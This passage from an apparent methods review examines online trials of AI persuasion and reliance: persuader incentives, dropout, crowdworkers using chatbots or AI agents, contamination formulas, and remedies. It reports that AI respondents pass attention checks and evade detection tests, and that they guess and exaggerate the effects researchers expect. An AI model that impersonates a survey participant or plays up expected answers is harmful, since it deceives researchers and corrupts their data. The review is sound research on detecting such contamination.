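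The 888 quiz takers answered ten questions with two options each, either alone or while chatting with a persuader. The persuader was either another Prolific worker or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Persuaders argued for the correct answer to some questions, chosen at random, and for the wrong answer to the others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

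Quiz takers chose the promoted answer 67.5% of the time when Claude argued for it and 59.9% when a human did. The gap was larger for wrong answers, which they chose 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with humans. People taking the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy fell to 62.4% when humans argued for wrong answers and to 55.1% when Claude did. Quiz takers lost money by accepting a wrong answer, so a wish to please the researchers is a less convincing explanation here than in a trial where changing a rating doesn't affect pay.

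Claude's advantage began at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each question, mainly because people became less willing to follow it towards wrong answers. A study with a single question would have found a larger advantage. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 did significantly better than humans only when arguing for wrong answers. That comparison is weaker because it reused the human persuaders from the first experiment instead of randomly assigning people to either DeepSeek or a human.

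Liu and colleagues had no group of unpaid persuaders, so their experiment does not show how much harder people tried for money. Human persuaders wrote an average of 14 words per question, and Claude wrote 70. People may have written less because they put in little effort or because they type slowly.

The trial by Hackenburg and colleagues offered some persuaders much more than others. Ordinary Prolific workers received £12 an hour, plus a £10 bonus if they finished in the top tenth, and the AI beat them by 8.2 points. The researchers also held a tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the best tenth to compete. This group received £24 an hour, about £8 more per conversation depending on their success, and a chance of a £1,000 prize. The AI beat them by 5.6 points and the elite debaters by 4.6. A trial that used only ordinary workers would therefore have overstated the AI's lead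 over skilled and motivated people, since its lead over ordinary workers was almost twice its lead over the debaters.

The better-paid persuaders were also more skilled and had practised more, so the narrower gap cannot be attributed to pay alone. Lack of effort does not seem to explain the remaining gap either. After about eight hours of coaching on how the AI argued, debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its remaining advantage apparently came from how much it could write in the time available.

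### Attention checks, exclusions and dropout

Researchers try to identify careless participants with attention checks, such as a question that tells people to select "strongly disagree". In the first experiment in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, 312 of 2,361 recruits failed checks for attention and bots before anyone was assigned to an arm. Removing people at this stage cannot make the arms differ, but it limits the result to attentive people. Inattentive people also use chatbots and may be the most likely to accept a wrong answer without checking.

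Excluding participants after assignment is riskier, because the treatment may affect who is excluded. Holstein and colleagues assigned participants to a payment rule and then excluded anyone who twice failed a comprehension test on that rule. The targeted bonus had the most complicated rule, so the participants who remained in that arm may have been more capable than those in the other arms.

In Johnson's experiment, seven of the eight exclusions were for low engagement, and the final groups contained 24 low-stakes and 28 raised-stakes participants. If the groups started out equal, the low-stakes group lost six people and the raised-stakes group lost two. Low stakes should cause low engagement, so removing the least engaged people from the low-stakes group would make that group look better and could hide a benefit of higher stakes.

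Participants who leave during a study can cause the same problem. In an invented example, 100 people talk to a persuasive chatbot. It moves 80 of them by 10 points and has no effect on the other 20, so the true average effect is 8 points. If 15 of those 20 get annoyed and leave, the average for the remaining 85 is 800 ÷ 85 = 9.4 points. Nobody leaves the control arm, and its average does not change, so the trial overstates the effect by 1.4 points.

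*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) had uneven dropout of this kind. After assignment, 32 people left the arm in which a chatbot argued against their conspiracy theory, while three left one of the other two arms and none left the other. The researchers tried two remedies, one of which was to assume that the people who left had not changed their minds. In the invented example, this would give the correct average of 8, but the estimate would be too low if the chatbot had persuaded some people before they left.

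The other remedy was to calculate Lee bounds. Researchers trim the arm with less dropout until both arms have kept the same share of people, once by removing the highest scores and once by removing the lowest. The two results give a range for the effect. This range applies only to people who would have stayed whichever arm they were assigned to, and it assumes that the treatment did not drive some people away while keeping others who would have left. Hackenburg and colleagues used the same method in two studies where dropout differed between arms.

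Some dropout has little to do with persuasion. *The AI's Poker Face* analysed only 616 of the 1,082 people who accepted its voice study, but many of the others had never opened the survey or the conversation software. Dropout caused by technical faults is less worrying than dropout caused by annoyance if the faults affect every arm equally. In the second study of *Just the Facts* (2026), which also used AI to challenge conspiracy beliefs, eight of 26 dropouts followed a failed connection to the model. Among the remaining participants, dropout was still 3.7% in the standard AI arm and under 1% in the other two, but losses this small can cause only limited bias.

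A warning may also cause participants to drop out. In the second experiment on political persuasion and AI literacy, 7.9% of the control group dropped out after assignment, compared with 10.3% of those given a general warning and 11.6% of those given a specific one. These differences could be due to chance. If the warnings did cause the most suspicious people to drop out, those who stayed would have been easier to persuade, and the experiment would have underestimated how well warnings work.

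### Experienced participants and those who never join

Frequent participants may have seen similar tasks before. A worker who remembers the answer to a well-known reasoning puzzle can reject an AI's wrong answer without careful thought, which makes overreliance look rarer than it is. Experienced workers may also recognise attention checks at a glance, so passing one is poor evidence that they read a chatbot's messages closely. Some may use AI tools to write their answers, which is a separate artifact.

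Researchers can screen out people who took part in their own earlier studies, as Marcoccia and colleagues did, but they rarely know what participants have done for other teams. Some people also enter the same study twice. *Just the Facts* kept 75 records from people whose first submission the researchers had excluded, and 58 of these people had already talked with the AI. Removing the records changed no comparison between arms by more than 0.78 points, so repeat entry had little effect on the results in that case.

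Selection begins before any of these checks, when people decide whether to join a platform. Researchers can recruit a sample that matches the national population in age, sex and ethnicity, but it will still include only people willing to read instructions and answer questions on a screen for a few pounds. People who would never sign up may be more suspicious of chatbots or less used to them, and they might be easier or harder to influence.

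Pay also affects who takes part. Holstein and colleagues cite research by Patel and others in which the reward structure of online contests changed who entered them. If a study that pays well finds less overreliance than one that pays badly, the better pay may have attracted more careful people rather than made participants more careful. Johnson and Marcoccia and colleagues avoided this problem by recruiting everyone on the same terms before randomly assigning the stakes.

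## Answers that participants produce with AI tools

Crowdworkers who want to save effort can ask a chatbot to answer for them. An AI-assisted response is an answer that a human participant produced with help from an AI tool. An AI respondent is an AI agent that completes a study in place of a person, reading the pages and filling in the answers by itself. Both can damage any online study, but they do particular harm to research on AI's influence. The researchers want to know how a person responded to one AI system, and they may receive the output of another. (Some researchers simulate participants with AI on purpose, but they know which answers came from a model.)

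### Polishing an answer, handing over a question, sending an agent

In the mildest case, a participant knows what she thinks and asks a chatbot to word it better. An article by Stanford's Graduate School of Business describes a survey of Prolific users in which about a third admitted having used AI for open-ended questions, most often because they needed help expressing their thoughts. Such polishing doesn't affect numerical ratings, but it matters when researchers analyse text. For example, a persuasion trial might ask people to explain why they changed their minds, to see which of the chatbot's arguments they repeat. If a participant uses another chatbot to tidy up the explanation and it adds an argument of its own, the researchers may attribute that argument to the conversation they were testing.

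Having an AI tool answer a question does more damage, because the content of the answer then comes from the model. It spoils control arms that are supposed to work unaided. It can also cause reliance trials, which compare people's answers before and after advice, to miss participants' reliance on AI. If a participant's first answer came from ChatGPT and she keeps it when the study's AI disagrees, the researchers will record that she trusted her own judgement over the AI's. If the two systems agree, even on a wrong answer, the researchers will set the case aside as one where the advice had nothing to change.

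When an AI agent completes a persuasion trial, no person is exposed to the arguments. The final rating measures how one model responds to another model's arguments.

In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) treat partial help and full delegation as ends of a continuum without clear boundaries. In their pilot study on Prolific, for example, one answer included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". The phrase shows that a model wrote at least part of the answer, but not whether a person read the question first.

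### Whether AI respondents are common

Much of the alarm about agents comes from *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025). Westwood built an AI respondent that took on a new demographic identity for each run and kept its earlier answers in memory. He gave it 20 standard attention checks 300 times each. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. This is unsurprising, since a language model always processes the question.

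This result shows that an agent can get through a survey, but not how many agents take part in real ones. Westwood says he does not believe they dominate online panels.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that Westwood and others do not distinguish between people who use AI for help, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that operate inside a recruitment platform without human involvement. An agent of the last kind would need an account with a credible history and would have to avoid looking like a coordinated group across many studies. Westwood tested only whether an agent could complete a survey it had been given.

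Rothschild and colleagues also object that Westwood withheld his code. According to his October 2025 draft, he released the code to reproduce the analyses and held back only the scripts that enter answers into a survey, to prevent misuse. The critics disclose that one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. *PNAS*, which published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply in May 2026. But their main objection does not depend on who makes it, because the rate at which AI answers pass checks doesn't measure how often participants submit them.

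Some of the same critics have tried to measure how often AI agents answer surveys. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. It detected agents in 11–16% of responses from Mechanical Turk and in 1% or fewer on each of the other platforms. Even the detected responses looked more like the work of scripted bots than of language models.

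According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded this study and built its detection tool. Westwood declined an invitation to take part and objects that outsiders cannot check the tool. In a pilot, the tool detected all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With no errors in 124 surveys, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4%, so the detections outside Mechanical Turk may all be false alarms. The tool could also have missed agents unlike the five in the pilot.

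Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), a university team, have since published an independent check, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. They kept the five tests that agents often failed and people rarely did, then counted how many respondents on each platform failed at least one.

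| Source of respondents | Number | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

The rate on Prolific did not differ significantly from the rate in person. A person who pastes in text or looks up an answer can also fail the tests, so these figures are not rates of agent use and are compatible with the much lower rates that Prolific's tool found. Mechanical Turk did badly in both studies. It stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, but many published studies of AI reliance and persuasion used it.

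Whether agents remain rare depends partly on what they cost. Zhang and colleagues asked an expert who knew their tests in advance to build an agent that would pass them, and the tests never detected it. But the agent took 22.5 minutes to complete a survey that took people about eight, and each run cost $6.23 when the survey paid $1, so anyone running it for the payment would have lost money.

Ordinary AI agents can complete surveys cheaply. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran nine agents through a survey 40 times each in January and February 2026. The most expensive cost $1.81 per survey, and three that ran on the researchers' own computer cost only the electricity. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check caught them all. The agents differed most clearly from people in their written answers. Cost is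 evidently already a weak barrier to using agents, so the main barrier is platforms' identity checks. Low rates of agent use measured in 2026 are therefore weak evidence that rates will be low in 2027.

### How often people ask a chatbot for help

Human participants who consult a chatbot are a more common problem than agents, and estimates of how common vary widely. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025, with 250 people. They recorded copying, pasting and typing, and suspected AI use if someone copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted using AI. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

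The Prolific figure is four people out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 19%. The Mechanical Turk figure is 41 out of 49, and chance cannot explain such a wide gap between the platforms. However, about 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of the 49 may have been the same person or group. Xu and Malkin also had no independent record of who had used AI. They would have counted someone who wrote answers in a word processor and pasted them in as a chatbot user, and they would have missed someone who showed a chatbot a screenshot and used its answer only once.

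A larger study found a similar rate on Prolific. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed typing records from 928 participants in three studies between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted text they could not have typed themselves, although the researchers had taken steps to deter this.

Both estimates infer AI use from what happened on the survey page. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, instead examined chat histories that Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly had donated in an earlier study. The researchers also asked these workers for their Prolific records and could match the two for 408 of them. The records covered 712,930 submissions to more than 127,000 studies between December 2022 and February 2026.

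Sehgal and colleagues found every submission during which the worker messaged ChatGPT. They then used a language model to judge from the exchanges whether ChatGPT had answered a study question or contributed materially to an answer. Pure editing did not count. In a check of 100 submissions, the model's judgments matched a human reader's on 88.

Of the 408 workers, 68.4% had used ChatGPT in this way at least once, but such use affected only 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% (95% confidence interval: 0.72% to 1.32%). The rate did not rise detectably over more than three years. The 21 heaviest users, 5% of the workers, accounted for 64.1% of the affected submissions. Workers usually used ChatGPT briefly. 40% of affected submissions contained a single exchange, and in the rest, the time between the first and last messages was typically 29% of the study's length.

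Workers used ChatGPT for more than essays. About 55% of affected submissions involved help with something subjective or personal, such as an attitude or preference, and 52% involved knowledge or reasoning, with some involving both. An opinion that a worker gets from ChatGPT is useless in a persuasion trial, even if it is sensible, because the trial is meant to measure the worker's own opinion.

Researchers approved 99.6% of the affected submissions for payment, compared with 99.7% of unaffected ones. Among the cases that researchers had either paid or rejected, Sehgal and colleagues confirmed 60 in which the study's instructions, visible in the chat, prohibited AI, and researchers had paid for all 60.

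The 1% figure has errors in both directions. About three-quarters of the workers also used another chatbot more than once a month, and the study's data did not include those conversations. But all 408 used ChatGPT at least weekly, compared with about 63% of a broader Prolific sample, so their rate may be higher than the platform's. People who cheat often may also have been less willing to share their records. Sehgal and colleagues point out that those who declined had used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed, but the two groups may still have differed in how often they used it on studies.

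Errors by the classifying model matter less, because workers sent ChatGPT any message at all during only 1.76% of submissions. Even if they had asked for an answer every time, the rate in these histories could not be higher than that.

### How the estimates fit together

The estimates of 1%, 9%, 68% and 84% are percentages of different things. The 68% is a share of the 408 workers, and the 1% is a share of their submissions, which averaged about 1,750 per worker. Someone who asked ChatGPT for help once in three years counts fully towards the 68% but adds almost nothing to the 1%. Only 13.5% of the workers had help with 2% or more of their submissions.

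AI use was also concentrated among some workers. About a third never used ChatGPT, while the 21 heaviest users averaged more than 200 affected submissions each. If every submission had the same 1% chance of involving ChatGPT, a worker with 1,750 submissions would have used it about 17 times, and almost nobody would have avoided it entirely.

Sehgal and colleagues also used self-reports to estimate AI use, in a separate sample of 2,500 workers. They asked some workers directly whether they had ever used AI to help complete a Prolific study, and 11.3% said yes. Others answered a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list are true of them but not which ones. Only some of these lists included the statement about AI, so the difference in average counts estimates the share of people who had used AI, without identifying them. That estimate was 14.2%, not significantly different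 from the figure from the direct question.

About 63% of this sample used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68% of those people had used it on a study, the same share as among the observed workers, then at least 43% of the whole sample would have done so. Some of the gap may arise because the observed workers had long records and so more opportunities to use it. People may also forget that they used it, and a list experiment only protects against embarrassment. Self-reports are therefore likely to miss occasional use.

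Differences between tasks explain much of the remaining gap on Prolific. Xu and Malkin's survey had several open questions, while many of the 127,000 studies in the chat records needed only a few clicks. Those records also included some submissions that workers abandoned or were not eligible to finish. Xu and Malkin also counted answers that workers had used AI only to polish, because they could not distinguish these from answers the AI had written. The 84% figure comes from a different platform with a long history of poor data.

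None of these estimates is specific to trials of AI persuasion or reliance. Sehgal and colleagues found that help was more common in longer and better-paid studies, and *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026), a review of the evidence, places text-heavy tasks at the highest risk. Submissions to a trial in which people type messages for 15 minutes are therefore probably affected more often than the average submission. For such a trial on Prolific, 1% seems too low, and a rate closer to 9% is plausible.

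### When assisted answers shrink an effect

The simplest bias arises when some answers ignore the treatment. Suppose that a share *c* of the answers in each arm come from a chatbot that never saw the persuasive message, and that these answers average the same in both arms. The rest come from people who respond normally. Then

treatment average = (1 − c) × people's average with the treatment + c × chatbot's average

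control average = (1 − c) × people's average without it + c × chatbot's average

The chatbot's contribution is identical in the two lines, so it disappears when researchers subtract one from the other:

measured effect = (1 − c) × true effect

If *c* is 10%, a true effect of 0.40 standard deviations would be measured as 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation with the same result. At 1%, the measured effect would be 0.396, too small a difference to notice. At 40%, roughly the share of Mechanical Turk respondents who failed the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the measured effect would be 0.24.

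Detecting a smaller effect also requires a larger sample, because the number of participants needed grows with the inverse square of the effect. If the effect shrinks by 10%, a study needs 1 ÷ 0.9² = 1.23 times as many participants, or 23% more. In the simulations in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, the increase was up to 30%.

Some of Xu and Malkin's results suggest that many participants who use AI tools ignore the treatment. Only 67% of suspected AI users passed a simple multiple-choice question about a paragraph they had just seen, compared with 91% of the others, although the leading chatbots all answered it correctly. The suspected users who failed may have used a chatbot for the open questions and clicked through the rest without reading. This would dilute an effect just as ordinary inattention does, but it is harder to notice because the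 written answers are fluent.

The same factor applies when only the control arm uses outside AI. In an invented trial, people answer 60% of questions correctly alone and 72% with the AI being tested. If 20% of the control arm secretly use an equally good chatbot, that arm averages 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 72 = 62.4%. The measured benefit falls from 12 points to 9.6, which is again (1 − 0.2) times the true benefit. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports that the people caught using chatbots outperformed other participants by up to 1.5 standard deviations, which shows that outside help can raise performance a great deal.

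Whether AI use in the control arm is an artifact depends on the research question. A control arm whose participants can use ChatGPT freely is the right comparison if a company wants to know what its new assistant adds for people who already have ChatGPT. But if a regulator wants to know what AI adds compared with no AI, the same control arm makes the estimate too low.

### When they inflate it

An AI respondent that reads the treatment may react to it more strongly than people do. Westwood tested this with an experiment that Mummolo and Peterson had also used. It measures Americans' support for a military strike against a country that is described either as a democracy or as not a democracy. In more than 84% of trials, the AI respondent correctly guessed that the researchers expected less support for striking a democracy. Its support differed by about 34 percentage points between the two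 descriptions, compared with about 9 points among Mummolo and Peterson's human participants.

The general formula has a term for each kind of respondent:

measured effect = (1 − c) × effect on people + c × effect on AI respondents

If 10% of a sample were AI respondents like Westwood's, the measured effect would be 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 34 = 11.5 points, more than a quarter larger than the 9-point effect on people. Contamination inflates the measured effect when AI respondents react more than people do, and shrinks it when they react less. The dilution formula is the special case in which the effect on AI respondents is zero.

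Westwood interprets the larger difference as a synthetic demand effect, but the model may instead have learned from published research that people are reluctant to attack democracies and reproduced that finding. Either explanation would inflate the result. The problem was smaller in a second experiment, on attitudes to welfare, where AI respondents confirmed the hypothesis only about 3 points more than people did. The purpose of an AI persuasion trial is easy to guess, so a model might well report the change of mind that the researchers seem to want.

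Assisted answers can create a false effect if they are more common in one arm. Suppose that a treatment has no effect and people in both arms give an average rating of 50, but a chatbot asked for a rating gives 70. If the treatment arm is more tiring, and 10% of its participants have a chatbot answer the final question compared with 2% of the control arm, the averages become 52 and 50.4. The difference of 1.6 points would look like a treatment effect, and it is about a third of the effect that ordinary crowdworkers had as persuaders in the trial by Hackenburg and colleagues.

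AI-generated answers are especially likely to distort surveys of opinions about AI. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the detection tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. The Mechanical Turk sample initially rated the practice as much more ethical than people tested in person did (2.33 against 0.86), but after the researchers removed the suspected AI answers, its average fell to 1.22 and the difference was no longer significant. Some of the excluded respondents may use AI on surveys and sincerely approve of it. But a study of trust in AI that recruited from this pool would still have reported attitudes that most people do not hold.

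### How well the remedies work

Asking participants not to use AI takes little effort, but the evidence that it works is weak. Xu and Malkin had 50 Prolific participants agree to answer without AI and suspected none of them of using it, compared with four of the 50 who had not been asked. The difference could easily be due to chance. In *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution*, Rilla and colleagues cite research by Veselovsky and others in which up to 24% of crowdworkers used a language model after researchers had asked them not to. Participants can also learn from the request that the researchers are thinking about AI, which is undesirable in a study of AI's influence.

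Requests for human answers only had a clearer effect on some agents. Xu and Malkin told three commercial agents to fill in their survey. Claude's agent completed it in 17 of 30 attempts without such a request and refused in all 30 with one. Perplexity's agent completed it in 21 of 30 attempts without the request and 7 of 30 with it. Gemini's agent refused every version of the survey.

Researchers can also ask at the end whether a participant used AI. All 150 of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants said no, including five whose copying and pasting suggested that they had. The AI agents in the same experiment reported using AI in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed, but only one of the nine agents tested by Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues did so regularly.

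Blocking copy and paste worked less well overall. Xu and Malkin tried it with 51 people on Mechanical Turk and estimated that at least 27.5% may still have used AI. This is well below 83.7%, but the two figures are hard to compare because blocking paste also removed the main sign of AI use. In addition, 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Some people who could not paste a chatbot's answer evidently wrote a careless one instead. Xu and Malkin did not test blocking on Prolific, where the result might be better.

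Records of typing are the most accurate check so far. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, typing patterns alone flagged every agent that had only basic instructions and none of the 211 people tested in person. They flagged 1.5% of respondents on Prolific and 37% on Mechanical Turk. These records are much less useful for questions that need no typing. Of the affected submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, 52.6% involved choices, ratings or exact answers, and the main outcome of a persuasion trial is usually a rating. Researchers should tell participants about the recording, but doing so may cause an observation effect.

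Detection leaves the question of what to do with a suspicious answer. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. Among those 44, 57% excluded such answers, 27% kept them with a label, and 14% included them without any special treatment. (Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in this survey.)

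Removing suspicious answers can bias a trial, as can any exclusion after random assignment. Screening people beforehand cannot catch those who start using a chatbot partway through the study. Researchers can report results with and without the suspected answers. They can also use the formulas above to calculate how much undetected AI use would change their conclusion.

Vetting workers across studies looks promising because a few workers account for most AI use. In the records that Sehgal and colleagues examined, removing the 21 heaviest users would cut the share of affected submissions from 1.00% to 0.40%. A single research team sees each worker once or twice and could not identify these people, but a platform could combine warning signs from hundreds of studies. The platform would rely on researchers to report their suspicions, but researchers approved nearly all of the affected submissions.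 The estimated reduction is also a best case, because Sehgal and colleagues identified the heaviest users with full hindsight, from the same records in which they measured the reduction. A platform would have to predict who will use AI next from incomplete evidence, and it would sometimes remove honest workers.

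## Tasks and conversations unlike ordinary use of AI

Even when participants read carefully, answer honestly and never open another chatbot, a study may put them in a situation that seldom arises outside it. A trial might ask someone with no interest in housing to discuss planning law with an unfamiliar chatbot, or ask someone who has never used an AI companion to imagine saying goodbye to one.

A study task unlike ordinary use of AI can expose people to an AI's influence who would never have started the conversation or would have left early. It can also change how people respond to that influence.

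| Feature of the study | Ordinary use | What the difference changes |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned topic | Users raise the topic themselves | Exposure and response |
| Minimum number of turns | Users can leave at once | Exposure |
| Unfamiliar chatbot | Users often know the system | Response |
| No searching allowed | Users can check elsewhere | Response |
| No feedback, or instant feedback | Feedback varies with the question | Response |
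| Imagined situation | Users have a real aim | Exposure and response |

Studies that assign a topic include people who would never have raised it, and these people may hold weaker views on it than those who would. Studies that ask participants to imagine a situation likewise include people who would never be in it, and their answers are predictions of what they would do.

Differences in exposure are easier to correct. Researchers who know what share of people would have such a conversation outside the study can multiply the measured effect by that share. But they need another experiment to learn what a participant would have done with a search engine open.

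### Paid exposure

Paid exposure is contact with a message or chatbot that happens only because researchers pay for it. The largest persuasion experiments depend on it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports experiments with nearly 77,000 British adults in which each model argued for a fixed position on an issue the participant had not chosen. Participants had to take at least two turns and could take up to ten. They were paid the same however long they stayed, yet the persuasive conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

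The researchers infer that people found it engaging to discuss politics with an AI. Participants received a fixed fee, so they earned nothing extra by staying longer, but some may have thought that leaving after two turns would look careless. The figure also doesn't measure how many people would start such a conversation, because everyone in the experiments had already agreed to take part.

A 200-word message written by GPT-4o shifted opinion by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale, and a conversation with the same model shifted it by about 3 points more. Models were more persuasive when they put more information in their replies. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would shift opinion by 15.9 points. Conversations of this kind contained 22.5 checkable claims on average, compared with 5.6 across all conditions. The researchers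 call the question of whether people would voluntarily sustain such demanding discussions a "critical bottleneck".

If few people would have such a conversation with an AI outside a study, even a large effect per conversation becomes tiny when averaged across a population. For example, if a conversation shifts opinion by 10 points and 2% of people have it, the average moves by 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points. A shift of this size could still matter in a close election, particularly if those people live in the places that decide it.

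The calculation assumes that the people reached would respond as paid participants do. People who volunteer to discuss politics with a chatbot may have firm views and move by only 4 points, which would move the average by 0.08 points. They may instead be undecided voters looking for arguments and move by 15 points, which would move the average by 0.3 points. A trial that assigns topics to everyone cannot show which is closer to the truth.

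Paying people to talk to chatbots can reverse which of two chatbots appears more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the relative effects of different models and methods probably generalise even if the absolute effects do not, because results from crowdworkers correlate strongly with results from nationally representative samples. But people in representative samples are also answering a survey. For example, a fact-heavy chatbot might shift paid participants by 16 points and a lighter, chattier one by 8. If 1% of the public would finish a conversation with the first and 3% with the second, the average effects would be 0.16 and 0.24 points, so the chatbot with the smaller effect in the trial would have the larger effect on the public.

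### What it costs to persuade a voter

Few researchers have tried to measure exposure directly. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) follows the political scientist John Zaller in dividing persuasion into two steps: a voter must receive a message and then accept it. Survey experiments measure acceptance among people who have received the message.

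Their first experiment, with 5,198 people on Prolific, compared a chatbot with a three-minute video of a teacher. Both argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher a month later. A second experiment, on three policies, compared a newer model with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, and the chatbot again had no advantage.

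Chen and colleagues then tried to recruit people for political conversations outside a survey. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and 55 people sent it at least one message. In a second campaign they offered $1 for a conversation, and 102 people had one. They also calculated the cost of recruiting through Prolific. For comparison, they used the price of an unskippable YouTube advertisement, which campaign practitioners put at $50 per 1,000 views.

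| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per extra supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, ordinary Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The last column is the cost of each contact divided by the chance that it gains a supporter. For Prolific, that is $2.39 ÷ 0.05 = $48. Chatbots appear cheaper, but this depends heavily on the assumed effects. Chen and colleagues assume that the chatbot would keep all of its effect in the survey, while the video would keep only 1%, because people pay less attention to advertisements when no researcher has told them to watch.

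The 1% figure was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts the team consulted. Their median estimate was 14%, and the highest was 60%. By the study's figures, the video's cost per supporter is $1 divided by the share of its survey effect that it keeps, so the cost falls from $100 at 1% to about $7 at 14%. The video becomes cheaper than every chatbot method once it keeps a little over 2% of that effect.

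The assumption about the chatbot is also optimistic. In the transcripts, Prolific participants were more willing to engage with the chatbot than people who came through Meta. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, an extra supporter through Prolific would cost about $340. The study is therefore weak evidence that chatbots persuade more cheaply than advertisements.

The evidence on the number of people reached is firmer, because it comes from what people did. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot two or more messages. Even with the full 5-point effect, support among everyone who saw the advertisement would rise by only 0.04 points. Showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 57,000 extra supporters, and having the chatbot talk to every active Prolific user in the country would produce about 5,500. The figure for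 the Meta advertisement may be too high, since people tend to respond more to a university than to other organisations.

Newer models have changed the acceptance step. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. On college fees for undocumented immigrants, four of the models raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advertisement. If the lasting effect of a conversation has grown in the same proportion since the earlier study, the cost of each supporter gained by a chatbot would fall by about a third. Better arguments do not by themselves increase the share of people who take up the offer of a conversation, which is 0.9%.

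### When people start the conversation themselves

People who worry about AI persuasion can reply that nobody needs to advertise a chatbot that the public already uses. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that more than 700 million people use ChatGPT every week, and that most of their messages ask for information or practical guidance. Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that voters increasingly treat AI systems as authorities on politics, and that someone who gained control of a popular system could influence them on a large scale.

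This reply removes much of the exposure problem. If 30% of voters ask a chatbot about an election and a slanted answer moves each of them by 1 point, the average across all voters moves by 0.3 points. A conversation that moves each participant by 10 points but reaches only 2% of voters moves the average by 0.2 points. However, the figures for ChatGPT cover every kind of question, so they do not show how many people ask about politics.

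A voter who asks a chatbot when the polls close and what each party would do about rents has chosen the subject and expects help. The answer might influence the voter through one omitted fact or a favourable adjective. A trial in which a chatbot argues openly for seven turns does not measure the effect of such an answer. That effect could be much weaker because the answer is brief, or surprisingly strong because the voter has no reason to resist it.

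*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) comes closer to this situation, though its subject is shopping. In two experiments, 2,012 people who often read e-books browsed a real catalogue of Kindle titles and chose one to keep. Some used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top without labelling them as sponsored. Others talked to an AI that actively promoted those books. When the AI could use any method of persuasion, 61.2% of participants chose a sponsored book, far more than when sponsored books were only placed prominently. Participants could then swap their book for $1, which gave them a reason to care about their choice.

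These readers were still in a paid study and used a shopping tool that the researchers gave them, but they were interested in books, had a practical aim and got something to take home. They were doing something many of them would do anyway, so the experiment is better evidence about shopping assistants than a political trial is about political chatbots.

### Decisions outside participants' expertise

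Reliance trials also often set decisions unlike those people ordinarily make with AI. Most of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowdworkers, and nearly half set tasks outside the participants' expertise. Seven simulated the AI instead of using a working system. Half of the studies reported that their participants or tasks limited what they could conclude.

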